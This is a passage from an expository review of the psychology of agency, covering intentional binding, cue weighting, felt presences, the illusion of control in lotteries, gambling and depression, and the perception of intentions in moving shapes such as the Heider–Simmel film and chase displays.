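Moore and colleagues therefore suggest that the brain combines several cues about who acted, including motor signals, sensations from the limb, prior thoughts and the situation, and gives more weight to the more reliable ones. In the standard version of this idea, each cue i yields an estimate xᵢ that varies from one occasion to the next with variance σᵢ². The combined estimate is a weighted average:

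x = Σ wᵢxᵢ, where wᵢ = (1/σᵢ²) / Σⱼ(1/σⱼ²)

A cue with half the variance of another gets twice the weight. If every cue is right on average and the cues' errors are independent, this weighting gives the weighted average with the lowest variance.

Suppose two people are pushing the pointer on a Ouija board and one of them supplies 20% of the push. Her motor signals indicate a share of 20%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The context misleadingly suggests a share of 80%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, because the pointer is heading for a letter she was just thinking of and her partner looks idle. The variances are 100 and 400, and each estimate is weighted by the inverse of its variance, so the motor signals get a weight of 0.8 and the context 0.2. She therefore estimates her share at 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 80 = 32%, only 12 points too high.

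After half an hour her fingers are numb, and the standard deviation of her motor signals has risen to 40 points, a variance of 1,600. Her motor signals now get a weight of 0.2 and the context 0.8, so her estimate becomes 68%. The context is no more misleading than before, and her motor signals are still right on average, but she now believes that she is doing most of the pushing. If her true share were 80% and the context suggested 20%, she would estimate only 32% with numb fingers. Faraday's sitters, whose fingers had grown stiff and numb while they waited for a spirit, may have been in a similar position.

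Moore and colleagues think strong outside evidence could even override a person's own record of what they did. They cite experiments on "choice blindness", in which participants pointed to whichever of two photographed faces they found more attractive and the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph. Participants would accept the wrong photograph and explain why they had chosen it.

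The formula does not determine which cues belong together. Tanaka (2024), in *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling*, points out that combining unrelated signals makes an estimate worse, so the brain must also judge whether they are connected. Causal-inference models include this judgment. For instance, a long gap between a key press and a tone makes it less likely that one caused the other, so each has less influence on when the other seems to occur.

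The priming experiment broadly supports the weighting idea, since the tone had less effect when participants pressed the key themselves and had good motor signals. In a follow-up, Moore and colleagues pulled the fingers of 24 people and varied the timing of the first tone. A matching tone shortened the estimates when it came one second before the movement but made no difference when it came ten seconds before.

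But they did not measure how reliable each cue was, so they could not test the formula itself. A tone may also be easier to perceive if one heard it a second earlier, whether or not one feels agency. This could explain the follow-up result, though not why the effect in the first experiment was larger for pulled fingers.

### Timing an act and its effect

Researchers use the term intentional binding for this shortening of the perceived gap between an act and its effect. Haggard and two colleagues described it in 2002 using a clock. Schmidt and Wagner (2025), in *Implicit and explicit sense of agency in individuals with obsessive-compulsive tendencies*, set out the usual procedure. Participants watch a clock hand that goes round once in about two and a half seconds. In one block of trials, they press a key whenever they like and report where the hand was when they pressed it. In another, they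 only hear a tone and report where the hand was when it sounded. In two further blocks, each press causes a tone 250 milliseconds later, and participants time either the press or the tone. Action binding is how much later they place the press when a tone follows it. Tone binding is how much earlier they place the tone when they have caused it.

Tone binding is usually larger than action binding. *A spatial-attentional mechanism underlies action-related distortions of time judgment* (Cao, 2023) reports an experiment in which participants judged a tone's timing 34 ms too late when a computer played it and 79 ms too early when they triggered it themselves, a shift of 113 ms. Action binding was 24 ms in a separate experiment.

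Haggard and colleagues also used magnetic brain stimulation to make people's fingers twitch. The twitch and the tone then seemed further apart, not closer together. Binding therefore appeared to depend on intention, so researchers adopted it as a measure of the sense of agency.

### Agency, causation or prediction

A voluntary key press differs from a twitch in more than intention. People also know when they are about to press the key, and they believe that the press causes the tone. Either the knowledge or the belief could shorten the perceived interval between the press and the tone. A key press also differs from hearing a first tone because people feel their finger move.

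*Decoding time from space* (Han, Steinborn and Cao, 2026) describes an experiment in which Marc Buehner tested whether causation was enough to produce binding. An interval began with the participant's own key press, a machine pressing a lever, or a visual signal. Participants then had to press a key when they expected a flash. They pressed earlier after their own key press or the machine's lever press than after the signal, as though the interval were shorter. Buehner later repeated the 2002 clock study with a machine pressing the key in place of the magnetic twitch, and still found binding, though it was weaker.

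In 2019, Suzuki and colleagues used virtual reality to remove an action while keeping the sight of it. Participants pressed a virtual button, kept still while watching a recording of their virtual hand pressing it, or saw the button go down by itself. The researchers found as much binding with the recorded hand as with a real press. According to the team's own account, NeuroBanter's *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019), the recorded-hand condition lacked only the conscious intention and the direct feeling of the limb moving.

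Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2023), in *No Evidence in Favour of the Existence of 'Intentional' Binding*, kept the feeling of movement and tried to make every first event equally predictable. After a cross disappeared from the screen, participants pressed a key, an experimenter pushed their finger onto it, or a first tone or picture appeared without any movement. Participants then estimated the delay between this event and a second one, which was a tone in one experiment and a light in the other. Each analysis included 43 people.

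Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, set out to repeat the virtual-reality study in three experiments with 26 people each. They consistently found shorter estimates for real presses than for the recorded hand.

| Experiment | Own press | Passive movement or recorded hand | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues, tone | 287 ms | 303 ms | 336 ms |
| Kong and colleagues, light | 245 ms | 238 ms | 274 ms |
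| Wiesing and Zimmermann, same delay repeated in blocks | 271 ms | 335 ms | 308 ms |
| Wiesing and Zimmermann, delays in random order | 315 ms | 351 ms | 346 ms |
| Wiesing and Zimmermann, participants' own recorded movements | 378 ms | 410 ms | 411 ms |

Kong and colleagues conclude that prediction and sensory integration produce binding, and that intention does not. Their evidence is stronger against a large effect of intention than against a small one. In the experiment with the light, the data were nearly seven times more likely if pressing the key oneself made no difference than if it did. But that figure assumes that any effect could be as large as 122.5 ms, the largest in an earlier study. The conclusion holds for assumed effect sizes down to 57 ms, but the data are inconclusive for smaller ones. The data from the experiment with the tone are also inconclusive. In the priming experiment,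 Moore and colleagues found a difference of only about 20 ms between voluntary and involuntary movements.

Wiesing and Zimmermann draw the opposite conclusion, that binding depends on intention and not on causation. But participants who watched the recorded hand neither intended to press nor felt their finger move. In the light experiment by Kong and colleagues, a passive movement shortened the estimates even though participants did not intend it. The missing sensation could therefore explain Wiesing and Zimmermann's results, and both sets of results could be right.

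That would still not explain why Suzuki and colleagues found no difference. Wiesing and Zimmermann first suspected that people's estimates had drifted towards the average delay and hidden the effect. They tried presenting the same delay repeatedly, but this did not clearly reduce the drift, and the difference between real and recorded presses appeared whether or not the delay was repeated. They now suspect that the original study missed the effect because its hand-tracking was less precise, but they have not tested this.

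Cao questions the use of the clock. People tend to locate a fast-moving object where they are paying attention. Someone about to cause a tone attends to the clock hand before the tone sounds, whereas a computer's tone draws attention to the clock only afterwards. Cao confirmed this difference by flashing faint spots around the clock face and recording which ones people noticed. Another experiment compared tones that followed a key press with tones that followed a vibration on the finger, instead of with the computer's unannounced tones. Both the press and the vibration came 250 ms before the tone. Among 39 participants, the two kinds of tone no longer differed significantly.

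This explanation can't cover experiments in which people estimate a delay, because those experiments don't use a clock. Han and colleagues cite a direct comparison of the two methods by Siebertz and Jansen, who found moderate evidence that how much binding a person shows with one method is unrelated to how much they show with the other. Studies of "intentional binding" may therefore have measured two different things.

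Cue integration offers another explanation: people perceive an uncertain event as closer in time to a more certain one. In *Increased temporal binding during voluntary motor task under local anesthesia*, Kirk Driller, Fradet and colleagues (2023) numbed the index fingers of 14 people. Their estimates of the delay between pressing a button and hearing a click fell from 283 to 213 ms. Without touch, they may have been less sure when they had pressed the button and so placed the press closer to the click. This seems more natural than supposing that numbness made them feel more in control. However, the result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and participants could still see their hands and hear the button.

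Tanaka fitted twelve models to clock data from 76 people. Models in which people first judge whether the press caused the tone generally did better than models in which they always combine the press and the tone. The results suggested that people expect an action to take effect at once, and that this expectation shortens the interval they perceive. Tanaka did not test involuntary movements, so the models do not show whether intention has an additional effect.

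Binding also differs from what people report about their agency. Schmidt and Wagner divided 29 healthy people by their obsessive-compulsive tendencies. Those with stronger tendencies scored lower on a questionnaire about their general sense of control but showed no significant difference in binding. In *Intentional binding decreases during learning*, Seghezzi, Parés-Pujolràs and Haggard (2025) had people learn by trial and error when to harvest crops in a computer game. People generally report more control as they get better at a task, but here binding fell as they learned. This happened only when feedback was imprecise but stable and the tone was irrelevant to the task.

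Haggard, who helped discover the effect, co-wrote that paper, which calls binding a "widely used, though debated" proxy. Seghezzi and colleagues accept that any two associated events may show binding but argue that voluntary action can add to it. They cite a 2019 meta-analysis that found that both intentional action and predictability contribute.

One case suggests that intention can affect perceived timing in another way. Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025), in *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, studied one person whose brain–machine interface detected an intended hand movement and stimulated the muscles to produce it. The participant perceived intended movements 171 ms earlier than movements the researchers triggered when the participant had no intention to move. The perceived time of the tone that followed did not change. For this person, intending to move therefore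 made the movement seem closer in time to the intention and further from the tone.

Some researchers still treat a shorter interval as a sign of a stronger sense of agency, as in *Mirror-gazing-induced dissociation impairs self-reported and implicit sense of agency* (2026). Intention may contribute to binding, but prediction, causal belief and attention can produce much the same result, so a shorter interval is not direct evidence of a stronger sense of agency. This also weakens part of the case from the priming experiment. Participants could not predict when the motor would move their fingers, which might explain why they judged those intervals longer than the ones they started themselves. This objection applies less to the effect of the matching tone, which appeared both when participants moved their own fingers and when the motor moved them.

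### Feeling that somebody is there

Failing to recognise their own part in an event might also lead people to detect someone else. Mountaineers, shipwreck survivors and people with Parkinson's disease have reported feeling sure that somebody was close by when nobody was. The presence usually has a definite location, often just behind the person, and some people have offered it a chair or food. One patient with schizophrenia felt that his dead father's soul was behind him and interfering in his life. Vehar, Potheegadoo and Blanke (2022), in *Linking Agent Detection of Invisible Presences to the Self*, argue that people in such cases misperceive their own body as another person.

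Blanke's research group built a pair of robotic devices that can induce the feeling of a presence in healthy people. A blindfolded participant, with white noise playing through headphones, makes poking movements with a device in front of them. A second device copies these movements on the participant's back, either immediately or up to half a second late. Participants are more likely to feel a presence when there is a delay.

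According to the comparator model, the participant expects to feel a touch at the same moment as each poke. When the touch comes late, it no longer seems to be their own doing, even though their movement caused it. Failing to recognize their own action is a miss, and feeling that somebody else is there is a false alarm. Faraday's sitters made the same two errors, but with the robot, researchers can vary how well the touch matches the movement and see whether the participant feels a presence.

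A poke in the back might reasonably make someone suspect that somebody is behind them with or without the delay, so the poke alone can't explain the delay's effect. A harder objection is that a late touch may suggest another person because it is less predictable, without participants mistaking their own body for someone else's. It would help to know whether the participants who felt least responsible for the touch were also the ones who felt a presence. Independent replication would also be useful, since Blanke is an inventor on a patent covering the method and holds shares in a company that develops applications of it.

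Electrically stimulating the cortex where the temporal and parietal lobes meet also made a patient feel a presence. With repeated stimulation, the presence seemed to have intentions and to try to interfere. Vehar and colleagues conclude that errors about one's own body are the most basic source of felt presences, more basic than a readiness to detect agents in one's surroundings. They argue that the robot's users felt a presence without seeing or hearing anything that suggested an agent. But this shows only that the feeling does not require such sights or sounds. A climber who mistakes the wind for footsteps may feel followed without making any error about their own body.

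## Overestimating control over outcomes

The illusion of control is psychologists' term for overestimating one's influence over an outcome. People can know exactly what they did and still be wrong about what it achieved. Clark and Wohl (2021), in *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*, imagine someone who is late for a meeting and steps into a lift knowing that its "door close" button doesn't work. They expect most people to press it anyway, repeatedly. When the doors shut, the passenger may wrongly believe that pressing the button closed them.

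### Contingency

Lift doors close by themselves sooner or later, so seeing them close after pressing a button proves little. The useful comparison is between how often the outcome happens when one acts and how often it happens when one doesn't. The difference is the contingency, ΔP:

ΔP = P(outcome | act) − P(outcome | no act)

Suppose a light comes on in 75% of the trials in which a woman presses a button and in 75% of the trials in which she doesn't. ΔP is 0.75 − 0.75 = 0, so she has no control. If she presses on 32 of 40 trials, the light will follow a press 24 times and come on without one only 6 times. The 8 trials without a press are her only evidence that the button is useless, and they are easy to overlook beside 24 apparent successes.

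People usually notice when an act makes a real difference, and roughly how much. But *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* reports that they consistently rate a useless cause as somewhat effective when ΔP is zero, meaning that the outcome is equally likely with or without the cause. Jenkins and Ward (1965) and Alloy and Abramson (1979) found that the size of this error depends on how often the outcome occurs. According to the summary of both studies in *Success-slope effects on the illusion of control and on remembered success-frequency* (Ejova, Navarro and Delfabbro, 2013), people judging how much a button controlled a light gave higher ratings when the light came on more often, even if the button did nothing. *The relationship between mood state and perceived control in contingency learning* reports that ratings are close to zero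 when the light rarely comes on.

Researchers now use this effect to create illusory control on purpose. In two experiments from *Inducing illusory control ensures persistence when rewards fade*, participants felt more control over a light bulb the more often it lit up. Those who felt more control persisted longer at a task when its rewards dwindled.

### Learning from coincidences

A rule that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972 to describe conditioning in animals offers one explanation. Each cue has a strength, V, which is how strongly the learner expects the outcome when the cue is present. After each trial, the strength of every cue that was present changes by

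ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

Here α depends on how noticeable the cue is and β on the outcome, and together they set the speed of learning. λ is 1 if the light came on and 0 if it didn't. ΣV is the total strength of all the cues present, so the part in brackets is how far off the learner's expectation was.

Pressing the button is one cue, and the background (the room and the apparatus) is another, present on every trial. Suppose αβ is 0.2 for both cues, both start with zero strength, and the learner alternates between pressing and not pressing. Since the light comes on in 75% of trials, replacing λ with 0.75 gives the average strengths across many learners.

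On the first trial, the learner presses. Nothing yet predicts the light, so the act and the background each gain 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15. On the second trial, the learner doesn't press, so only the background gains, by 0.2 × (0.75 − 0.15) = 0.12, reaching 0.27. On the third trial, the learner presses again. The two cues now add up to 0.42, so each gains 0.2 × (0.75 − 0.42) = 0.066. This brings the act to about 0.22, although it has no effect on the light.

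The background keeps gaining strength on trials without a press. By the ninth trial, the strengths of the two cues add up to 0.79, above 0.75. From then on, the learner expects too much when pressing, and the act loses strength.

| Trials completed | Strength of the act | Strength of the background |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| 48 | 0.05 | 0.72 |
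| 288 | 0.00 | 0.75 |

If the light came on in only 25% of trials, every strength in the table would be a third as large, so the rule reproduces the effect of frequent outcomes. It also predicts that people who act more will have a stronger and longer-lasting illusion, because they spend less time learning what the background does alone. For a learner who presses at random on 80% of trials, the average strength is about 0.31 after eight trials and still 0.15 after 48.

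Even for that learner, the illusion should have almost vanished after 288 trials. Barberia, Vadillo and Rodríguez-Ferreiro (2019), in *Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training*, tested this by giving one group 48 trials and another 288. The supposed cause and the outcome were both frequent but unrelated. They found moderate evidence that longer training made no difference to the illusion. Changing β would not make the rule fit this result. Even if people learn faster from a light than from its absence, the background should eventually account for all the lights, leaving none to attribute to the act. People may instead settle on a belief early and stop revising it, or keep giving extra weight to the trials in which the cause and the outcome occurred together.

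The idea that the illusion comes from learning is better supported than this rule. A rival explanation is that people believe they have control because it protects their self-esteem. *Pathological gamblers are more vulnerable to the illusion of control* points out that similar illusions arise when self-esteem is not at stake, for instance when people learn that somebody took a fake medicine and felt better. Clark and Wohl describe a study in which people with gambling problems overestimated how well a hypothetical medicine worked, in a task that did not resemble gambling.

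### Early wins and late wins

In 1975, Ellen Langer and Jane Roth reported an experiment in which people guessed the results of 30 coin tosses, rigged so that everybody guessed right 15 times. Participants who won mostly at the beginning rated their ability to predict tosses higher than those who won mostly at the end or at random intervals. Langer and Roth thought that early success led people to see the task as one of skill. If people had kept adjusting their expectations after each toss, recent tosses would have counted most, and those who won late would have felt most in control.

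In *Outcome sequences and illusion of control*, Eben, Chen and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment online with 289 people, using the original sequences of wins and losses. An animated woman asked "Heads or tails?" and a coin spun on the screen. People who won early remembered about 1.5 more correct guesses out of 30 than people who won late, and they expected 5.7 more out of the next 100. They also thought they would do better if distracted.

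Eben and colleagues consider this a successful replication with a smaller effect. They had planned to treat a result as decisive only when the data were at least ten times more likely with a difference between early and late winners than without one, or the reverse. No comparison between the two groups met that standard. The highest ratio for a single question was about 5, and the ratio for a total score across all five questions, which they added after seeing the data, was about 6. They also write that the effect appeared on the same three questions as in the original, but only two match. Langer and Roth found a difference in how good people thought they were at predicting, but none in how well they expected to do when distracted. The replication's data on predictive ability were inconclusive. FORRT's *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, an entry in a database of replications, reports that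 a second experiment by Eben and colleagues again found higher estimates after early wins.

The two questions that match may not measure control. Ejova and colleagues point out that asking people how many guesses they got right tests their memory. The future score they expect may depend on memory too. Remembering 1.5 extra successes in 30 tosses is equivalent to about 5 extra in 100, which is most of the difference in expected scores.

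Ejova and colleagues therefore asked 334 people directly why they had won. Participants bet on a computerised footballer's free kicks, choosing the player and the corner of the goal. Their choices did not affect the result, and everyone won 8 of 48 trials. People whose wins became more frequent gave the most credit to their own skill and strategy, although the groups did not differ in how many wins they remembered. This fits the learning account better than Langer and Roth's. However, improvement through practice is more plausible in a football game than in a coin toss, and wins were much rarer in this study, so both results could be right for their own tasks.

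### Choosing a lottery ticket

Langer's best-known experiments, also from 1975, were about lotteries. In one that Clark and Wohl describe, office workers paid a dollar for a ticket with a picture of a football player on it. Of the 53 buyers, 27 chose their ticket and the experimenter picked one for each of the others. Just before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back. Those who had chosen asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96.

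Another experiment tested involvement instead of choice. Some participants learned the three numbers on their ticket over several days, and others learned them all at once. Langer then offered to swap each ticket for one in a lottery with better odds. In the first group, 64% kept their original ticket, compared with 32% in the second. Langer concluded that choice, involvement, competition and familiarity lead people to treat games of chance as games of skill.

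A high price for a ticket does not show that its owner expects to win. People who picked a favourite player may have liked the ticket more, or may have dreaded selling it and then watching it win. The effect has also been hard to reproduce. A post on a statistics blog, *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), quotes a 1995 paper by Kühberger and three colleagues, who ran four experiments to replicate Langer's result and a similar one and failed each time. In Quebec, Robert Ladouceur's team also struggled to find an effect on confidence or betting in coin and dice games. They had more success when they asked experienced gamblers to think aloud while playing a slot machine or roulette. Most of the thoughts the gamblers voiced about the game were mistaken, and many confused skill with chance.

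Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) expected to confirm that choosing gives people an illusion of control. In *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, they report 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. In the first seven, nearly 3,600 people played lotteries in which they either chose their numbers or colours or had a computer assign them. The researchers varied whether the computer drew the winner before or after the choice, how hard the odds were to work out, and whether participants rated their chances or bet money on them. Choosing made no significant difference in any of the seven. In the first experiment, choosers rated their chance of winning at 5.49 on a nine-point scale, and the others rated theirs at 5.45. Choosing among identical-looking chocolates also did not make people expect a tastier one.

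Because the measures might have been too crude to pick up any effect, Klusowski and colleagues ran a lottery in which, for some participants, the numbers had different known chances of winning, so choosing gave real control. Among these participants, those who chose bet 25 cents on average and the others bet 20 cents. When all the numbers had the same chance, both groups bet 18 cents.

Choice finally seemed to matter when the researchers hid a dollar in one of several identical boxes and asked participants for the probability that it was in their own box.

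| Boxes | Box chosen | Box assigned | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 50.9% | 49.0% | 50% |
| Three | 35.6% | 32.1% | 33.3% |
| Four | 28.1% | 25.7% | 25% |
| Three, with a statement that the odds were equal | 35.7% | 33.7% | 33.3% |

Klusowski and colleagues attribute the gap to beliefs some people already held about the boxes. Suppose one person in five thinks the middle of three boxes has a 50% chance and the other two have 25% each. If these people can choose, they take the middle box and rate it at 50%. If a computer assigns boxes at random, they get the middle one a third of the time, and their average rating is (50 + 25 + 25) / 3 = 33.3%. Everybody else rates their box at 33.3% whether they chose it or not. The average rating is then 36.7% among people who choose, more than three points higher than among people who are assigned a box, even though choosing has not changed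 anyone's beliefs.

To test whether choosing a box creates an illusion of control, the researchers compared how highly people rated the box they thought most likely to win. If choosing creates the illusion, that rating should be higher after a choice. In the last experiment, it was 38.0% before anyone had a box, 37.3% after people chose one and 40.6% after they were randomly assigned one. The previous experiment also showed no rise after a choice. Between a quarter and a third of the participants who gave estimates in advance already rated the boxes unequally, even though the researchers had told them the odds were equal.

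This is good evidence that choosing does not inflate people's estimates of their odds, but somewhat weaker evidence that prior beliefs caused the gap in the table. In the last two experiments, choosers rated their own box at most about one percentage point higher than the other participants did. This difference was not significant, so there was hardly any gap left to explain. Prior beliefs also cannot explain one result from the earlier experiment with three boxes. People who had to rate every box gave an assigned box only 30.4% on average, when random assignment should have brought the average to 33.3%. Some may have distrusted the computer's pick, though the low ratings did not recur in the later experiments with three boxes.

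*Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?* (Monson, James and colleagues, 2024) repeated the final experiment with 3,064 people. The share who gave unequal odds was 20.7% before any selection, 22.2% after an assignment and 22.0% after a choice. This was substantial evidence that choosing had no effect. Unequal odds were more common among people with more severe gambling problems and among those who believed in fate, horoscopes and lucky numbers. These people may misunderstand how chance works without thinking that they control it.

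Clark and Wohl accept that choosing by itself has very little effect, but they suspect that Klusowski and colleagues have refuted an oversimplified version of Langer's account. They argue that people who buy real lottery tickets pick birthdays because they already think those numbers are special, and that Langer treated choice as only one of several influences. Their reply is partly fair, because nobody in the box experiments threw dice, competed with anyone or followed a ticket for days, so the results provide little evidence about involvement, competition or familiarity. But choice was the factor in Langer's most famous experiment, and large tests of it have found almost no effect.

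Participants in Pailhès and Kuhn's card trick had a better excuse for misjudging their control than Klusowski and colleagues' participants, who had little reason to think any box was special. Cutting the deck normally does affect which card comes up.

### Underestimating control

Participants who never have any control in an experiment can overestimate their control but not underestimate it, just as a detection test that presents only cases without agents can reveal false alarms but not misses. Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011) argue in *Keeping the illusion of control under control* that psychologists came to believe that people generally overestimate their control because they had mostly studied situations in which people had little. In their three studies, people who had a great deal of control underestimated it.

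The blog post *The illusion of the illusion of control* (Collins, 2016) describes a task in which participants judged how much clicking a mouse changed the colour of a screen. They overestimated their control when clicks worked 0% or 15% of the time, underestimated it when clicks worked 85% of the time, and judged it accurately when clicks always worked.

Gino and colleagues propose that people simply estimate their control imperfectly. Someone who is unsure may start from a middling guess and adjust it only part of the way towards the evidence. If the guess is 50% and the evidence gets a weight of 0.8, then

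estimate = 0.8 × actual control + 0.2 × 50

Actual control of 15% gives an estimate of 22%, and 85% gives 78%, so the same habit produces overestimates at the low end and underestimates at the high end. This need not be irrational, since people are weighting unreliable cues, as in the Ouija board example, and a general expectation is one of those cues. The formula also predicts an estimate of 90% for full control, but participants were accurate at 100%. This suggests that they relied less on the middling guess when every click worked and there was little to be unsure about.

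The ends of the scale have a similar effect. Suppose people with no control are equally likely to misjudge it by 20 percentage points in either direction. Nobody can report −20%, so half answer 0% and half answer 20%, and the average is 10%. Random error would therefore produce an average above zero in a task without control, even if people had no wish to feel powerful.

This evidence calls for some caution because doubts later arose about data in some of Gino's other papers. Don Moore states on Many Co-Authors, a site where Gino's collaborators record who handled the data in their joint work, that Gino handled all the data files for this paper and that he never had access to the raw data. He also reports that a direct replication of the second of the three studies found largely similar results. That replication is now the main evidence for underestimation.

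Failing to recognize real control can be harmful. A patient who wrongly thinks a treatment makes no difference may stop taking it, whereas someone who wrongly believes in a lucky lottery number loses only the price of the tickets, unless the belief leads them to keep buying.

### Depression and accuracy

In their 1979 experiment, Alloy and Abramson tested 144 students with symptoms of depression and 144 without. The students without symptoms overestimated their control of the light, while those with symptoms judged it fairly accurately. This result became famous and led to the theory of depressive realism, which holds that depressed people see their own influence more accurately because they lack a comforting illusion.

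Later results were mixed. *moderately more than you wanted to know depressive realism*, an online review, describes a 1985 study in which depressed students felt *more* control than others when somebody was watching them. A 1995 study of 45 women gave the theory only limited support. Moore and Fresco (2012) combined 75 studies with 7,305 participants and found a very small difference in the predicted direction (d = −0.07, less than a tenth of a standard deviation). Depressed and non-depressed participants were both too optimistic on average, the depressed ones somewhat less so. The difference shrank to 0.03 in studies that had an objective standard of accuracy, so the theory had little support where accuracy could be checked.

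*Sadder ≠ Wiser* (Dev, Moore and colleagues, 2022) tested the theory again with samples of 248 and 134 people, varying how much control they had. (Don Moore worked with Gino and is not the Moore of the meta-analysis.) In the first sample, people with more depressive symptoms overestimated their control, as InsideHook's *Sadly, Depression Might Not Make You More Realistic* reports. In the second, a group of students, symptoms did not predict a bias in either direction. InsideHook adds that it is debatable whether this was a direct replication, so the 1979 result may still hold under its original conditions. The broader claim that depression makes people more realistic now has little support.

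Even when the effect appears, depressed people may not be reasoning better. *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* points to how often people press the button as a possible explanation. Depressed participants tend to press less, so they see fewer chance pairings of a press and a light. If the illusion of control is learned from these pairings, anyone who pressed as rarely would have a weaker illusion, depressed or not.

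The gaps between trials may also matter. *Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning* reports that Msetfi and colleagues found the effect only when the light came on often and the gaps were long. During a gap, nobody can press the button and the light stays off. Suppose somebody presses on 20 trials and refrains on 20, and the light comes on 15 times in each case. ΔP is zero if only the trials count. If that person also treats 40 gaps as occasions with no press and no light, the light has come on in only 15 of 60 occasions without a press, so ΔP is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 and a belief in moderate control is correct. On that reading, the students without symptoms were answering a slightly different question from the one the experimenters intended, and the depressed students were ignoring some of the evidence.

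### Sharing a task with a machine

Clark and Wohl describe slot machines with a button for stopping the reels. The result is already settled when the reels start to spin, so the button can't change it, yet many gamblers who win after pressing it feel strongly that they caused the win. A useless control can do some good. In one experiment, patients with panic disorder breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide, which tends to cause anxiety. Those who had a dial that supposedly lowered the carbon dioxide felt less anxious and had fewer panic symptoms, although the dial did nothing.

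With AI assistance, the person usually does have some influence on the outcome, but it is harder to say how much. In *Whose mind is it anyway?*, Villa, Barth and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on technologies meant to improve memory, attention or decision-making. They screened 434 papers published between 2003 and 2023, found 27 that dealt with the user's sense of agency, and concluded that the field lacked objective ways to measure it. Researchers mostly relied on post-task questionnaires and interviews, or on intentional binding.

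Villa and colleagues then analysed brain recordings from 27 people playing a card game about risk, both when the players believed an AI system was helping them and when they did not. Electrical activity in two frequency ranges, alpha and low beta, differed between the two conditions. The researchers propose using such activity to track from moment to moment how much control a user feels. But believing they had help could also change how closely people pay attention or how much risk they take, and either might alter the recordings. A difference in brain activity also cannot show whether a player's feeling of control was correct.

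To test that, an experimenter would have to vary how much the user's input affects the result, as Gino and colleagues did with the mouse, and ask users how much control they think they have. Suppose an assistant produces an acceptable report 90% of the time, whether or not the user edits its draft. Editing then has a ΔP of zero for getting an acceptable report, but a user who edits every draft will usually see success follow. The experiments with lights suggest that this user will overestimate the value of the edits. Wegner and Wheatley's condition of exclusivity suggests that users could also underestimate their control, because the assistant is an obvious rival cause. A user who notices this may credit the assistant even for work the user did.

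## Seeing intentions in moving shapes and in accidents

Gamblers and card-trick spectators misjudge what they themselves have done. People watching something else move have only its movement to go on, without any motor signals or private thoughts. The movement alone often leads them to see an aim, even in a piece of cardboard.

### A film about two triangles and a disc

The classic demonstration is a film described in Heider and Simmel's *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944). They made it by photographing a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc on a glass plate, shifting the pieces slightly between shots. The film lasts about two and a half minutes, and the only other thing on the screen is a rectangle with a section that opens and closes like a door. The triangles collide several times, the disc goes into the rectangle, and the large triangle follows it in. The disc gets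 out and circles the rectangle with the small triangle. At the end the large triangle, now alone, hits the rectangle's walls until they break.

Three groups of undergraduate women watched the film twice. The 34 women in the first group only had to write down what happened. One described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, though even she called the large triangle "he" near the end. The other 33 described the shapes' movements as the actions of living things, which were birds in two reports and people in most of the rest. Nineteen told a connected story. In a typical one, a man has arranged to meet a girl, who turns up with another man. The men fight, the first man corners the girl in a room, and the second lets her out.

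Heider and Simmel told the 36 women in the second group beforehand to interpret the movements as the actions of people, then asked them ten questions, such as what kind of person the big triangle was. Thirty-five used words like "aggressive", "bad-tempered" or "bully". Thirty-three said the disc went into the house out of fear or for protection, and 18 thought the triangles were two men fighting over a woman. The third group, of 44, saw the film backwards. All but two again described human actions, but their stories varied much more. One was about a prisoner and his executioner, and another was about parents arguing over a child.

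The agreement within the second group suggests that viewers based their interpretations on particular features of the movement. Heider and Simmel thought the large triangle looked strong mainly because it won the fight, driving the small triangle back until it stood motionless against the wall. The small triangle and the disc seemed to belong together because they came and went together.

But a viewer can tell a story about triangles without believing that triangles have minds. One woman in the first group was plainly joking when she wrote about a villain and a "sweet circle" and apologised for not having caught the exact conversation. Talk of intentions is also convenient. Heider and Simmel used words like "fight" and "chase" in their own list of scenes because a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated to follow.

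The film also had a plot, which Heider and Simmel created by moving the pieces, so viewers who recognised it were doing what anyone does when watching a cartoon. There was no comparison film of aimless movement, so the experiment yields no false-alarm rate. Heider and Simmel were studying how people's interpretations depend on what they see, and they said explicitly that they were not trying to find out whether the interpretations were correct.

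### Chases and wolfpacks

An experimenter who wants to count errors has to decide in advance which displays contain a chase. Tao Gao, George Newman and Brian Scholl built such displays for *The psychophysics of chasing* (2009). Several discs move about a screen, and in some displays one disc (the wolf) pursues another (the sheep). Viewers have to say whether there is a chase. Since the discs have no intentions, the correct answer depends on whether the program makes one disc's movements follow the other's position.

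Gao and colleagues varied the "chasing subtlety", which *Testing model predictions for a chase detection task* describes as how far the wolf strays from a direct, "heat-seeking" path. At a subtlety of zero, the wolf always heads straight for the sheep. At 30 degrees, it can head up to 30 degrees to either side of that line, so it weaves but still closes in. Viewers were good at spotting direct chases and got worse as the pursuit became less direct.

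In another task, participants steered the sheep themselves and tried not to get caught. They could see a direct wolf coming and dodge it, and a very indirect wolf posed little danger. A moderately indirect wolf was hard to notice but still effective. Gao and colleagues called this stalking, and it led participants to miss a disc that really was following them.

The direction an object faces also matters. In *The wolfpack effect* (2010), Gao, Gregory McCarthy and Scholl replaced discs with darts, which have a front. The darts moved at random but kept turning to point at a moving disc, and viewers had the impression that a pack was hunting it. Viewers lost this impression when the darts kept their sides to the disc, although the darts' orientation still depended on the disc just as exactly. Viewers were therefore responding to the darts facing the disc, not to just any regular connection between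 them.

The impression of a hunt is only partly false. The darts kept pointing at the disc as it moved, which is good evidence of some link to it, though they were not pursuing it.

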